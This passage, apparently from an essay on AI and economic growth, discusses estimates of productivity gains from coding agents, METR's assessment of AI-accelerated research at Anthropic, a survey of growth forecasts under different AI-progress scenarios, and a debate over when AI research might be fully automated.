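Demirer and colleagues conclude that human work is the bottleneck, and estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for tasks in the whole economy. With an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited AI work on half of the tasks in making software would raise output by 26% if people did no more of the remaining tasks than before. It would raise output to 2.5 times its earlier level if everyone moved to those tasks. The measured 30% is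 near the lower figure, so firms may gain much more once they reorganise around the tools. Even then, the gain would be a one-off until AI took over more of the remaining tasks.

The true gains may be smaller than the comparison suggests, because it was not a randomised experiment and developers may adopt a new tool when they are about to start a busy period anyway. But coding agents have improved since the paper came out in May 2026, so the gains may now be larger.

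### Automated AI research

AI companies themselves show larger effects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

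Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure is 1.4-fold when the data include models from other companies. At the lower end, there is hardly any acceleration to explain. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but a single doubling does not show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. To test that, researchers would need to know whether progress keeps speeding up when the number of chips stays the same.

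AI research is also changing quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest users among the researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 within one summer. This measures how much AI the researchers use, and their discoveries may not have risen in proportion.

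Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks mathematics is the best preview of what comes next. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours; these problems are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research suits machines even better, because a researcher can test whether a change makes a model more capable without a new theory to explain it.

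Research at Anthropic has sped up more than software releases. This may be because a computer can check a proof or score a model on a benchmark, which lets an AI system make many attempts without waiting for a person, while software also needs people to review it, adopt it and find it useful. Much of the economy is more like releasing software than proving theorems, so automated AI research could advance much faster than total output for some time. It would still matter for growth if it produced systems that could do the remaining work.

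### What forecasters expect

The most detailed survey of growth forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026. According to beSpacific's post of the same name, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and AI policy, 38 people with a record of accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. Respondents forecast US growth and other economic indicators, first without any assumption about AI progress and then assuming it is slow, moderate or rapid.

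The groups differ little in their general forecasts. In every group, the median respondent expects substantial advances in AI by 2030 and GDP growth of 2.5% a year, according to the working paper's abstract. Official and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (2026) reports that the average economist gives a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but only 14% to rapid progress.

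In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers and matches highly competent chief executives, while robots can do every task in automated factories. Growth forecasts for this scenario are higher, but still far from explosive. The figures for AI experts come from Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

| Median forecast of annual US growth if AI progress is rapid | 2030 | 2050 | Implied B |
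|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 0.41 |

The last column expresses the forecasts as B, the amount by which 1 divided by the growth rate falls each year in the gradualist equation. The economists' forecasts are almost exponential after 2030. The AI experts' forecasts accelerate nearly as strongly as Roodman's fits to history, which give a B of 0.43 to 0.63. If growth continued on the AI experts' path, it would pass 30% in about 2088. This is only a rough guide, because the medians for the two years may come from different people, and the forecasts cover one country.

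Disagreement about AI's abilities explains little of this. The median economist expects growth of about 2% if AI progress is slow and 3.3% in 2030 if it is rapid, so becoming certain of rapid progress would raise that economist's forecast by at most 1.3 percentage points. The two groups' forecasts for 2050 differ by 1.8 points even though both assume the same rapid progress. The gap between either group and the models of full automation is many times larger, and it is also about how capable machines would affect the economy.

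The economists' other answers suggest why they expect so little growth. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that in the rapid scenario they forecast total factor productivity growth of 2.5% in 2050 and a fall in labour force participation from 59% in 2030 to 55% in 2050. In Solow's model, with capital's exponent at one third, that productivity growth raises output per worker by about 3.75% a year. Falling participation reduces this by about 0.35 points, leaving output growth of 3.4% before any population growth, close to the 3.5% they forecast. In effect, the economists treat rapid AI as faster technical progress in an economy that still depends on human workers. That is reasonable if robots remain scarce or expensive, or if some human tasks still limit output, but it is harder to defend if firms can build the scenario's machines in large numbers.

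The survey also closed before the most striking results of 2026, and some forecasters have changed their minds since. Early in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He based this on the speed of progress in mathematics and AI research, not on growth figures, which had hardly changed.

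Later that month, Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They discussed how likely AI is to improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Kokotajlo thinks that AI companies will probably fully automate their research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he doubts that better software can sustain a long acceleration if the supply of chips and data is fixed.

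They disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do all human work. Erdil has argued elsewhere that growth about ten times faster than today's is plausible once AI can replace labour broadly, so his later date does not mean he doubts that growth could speed up. The economists in the survey could accept Kokotajlo's date and still expect 3.5% growth in 2050.
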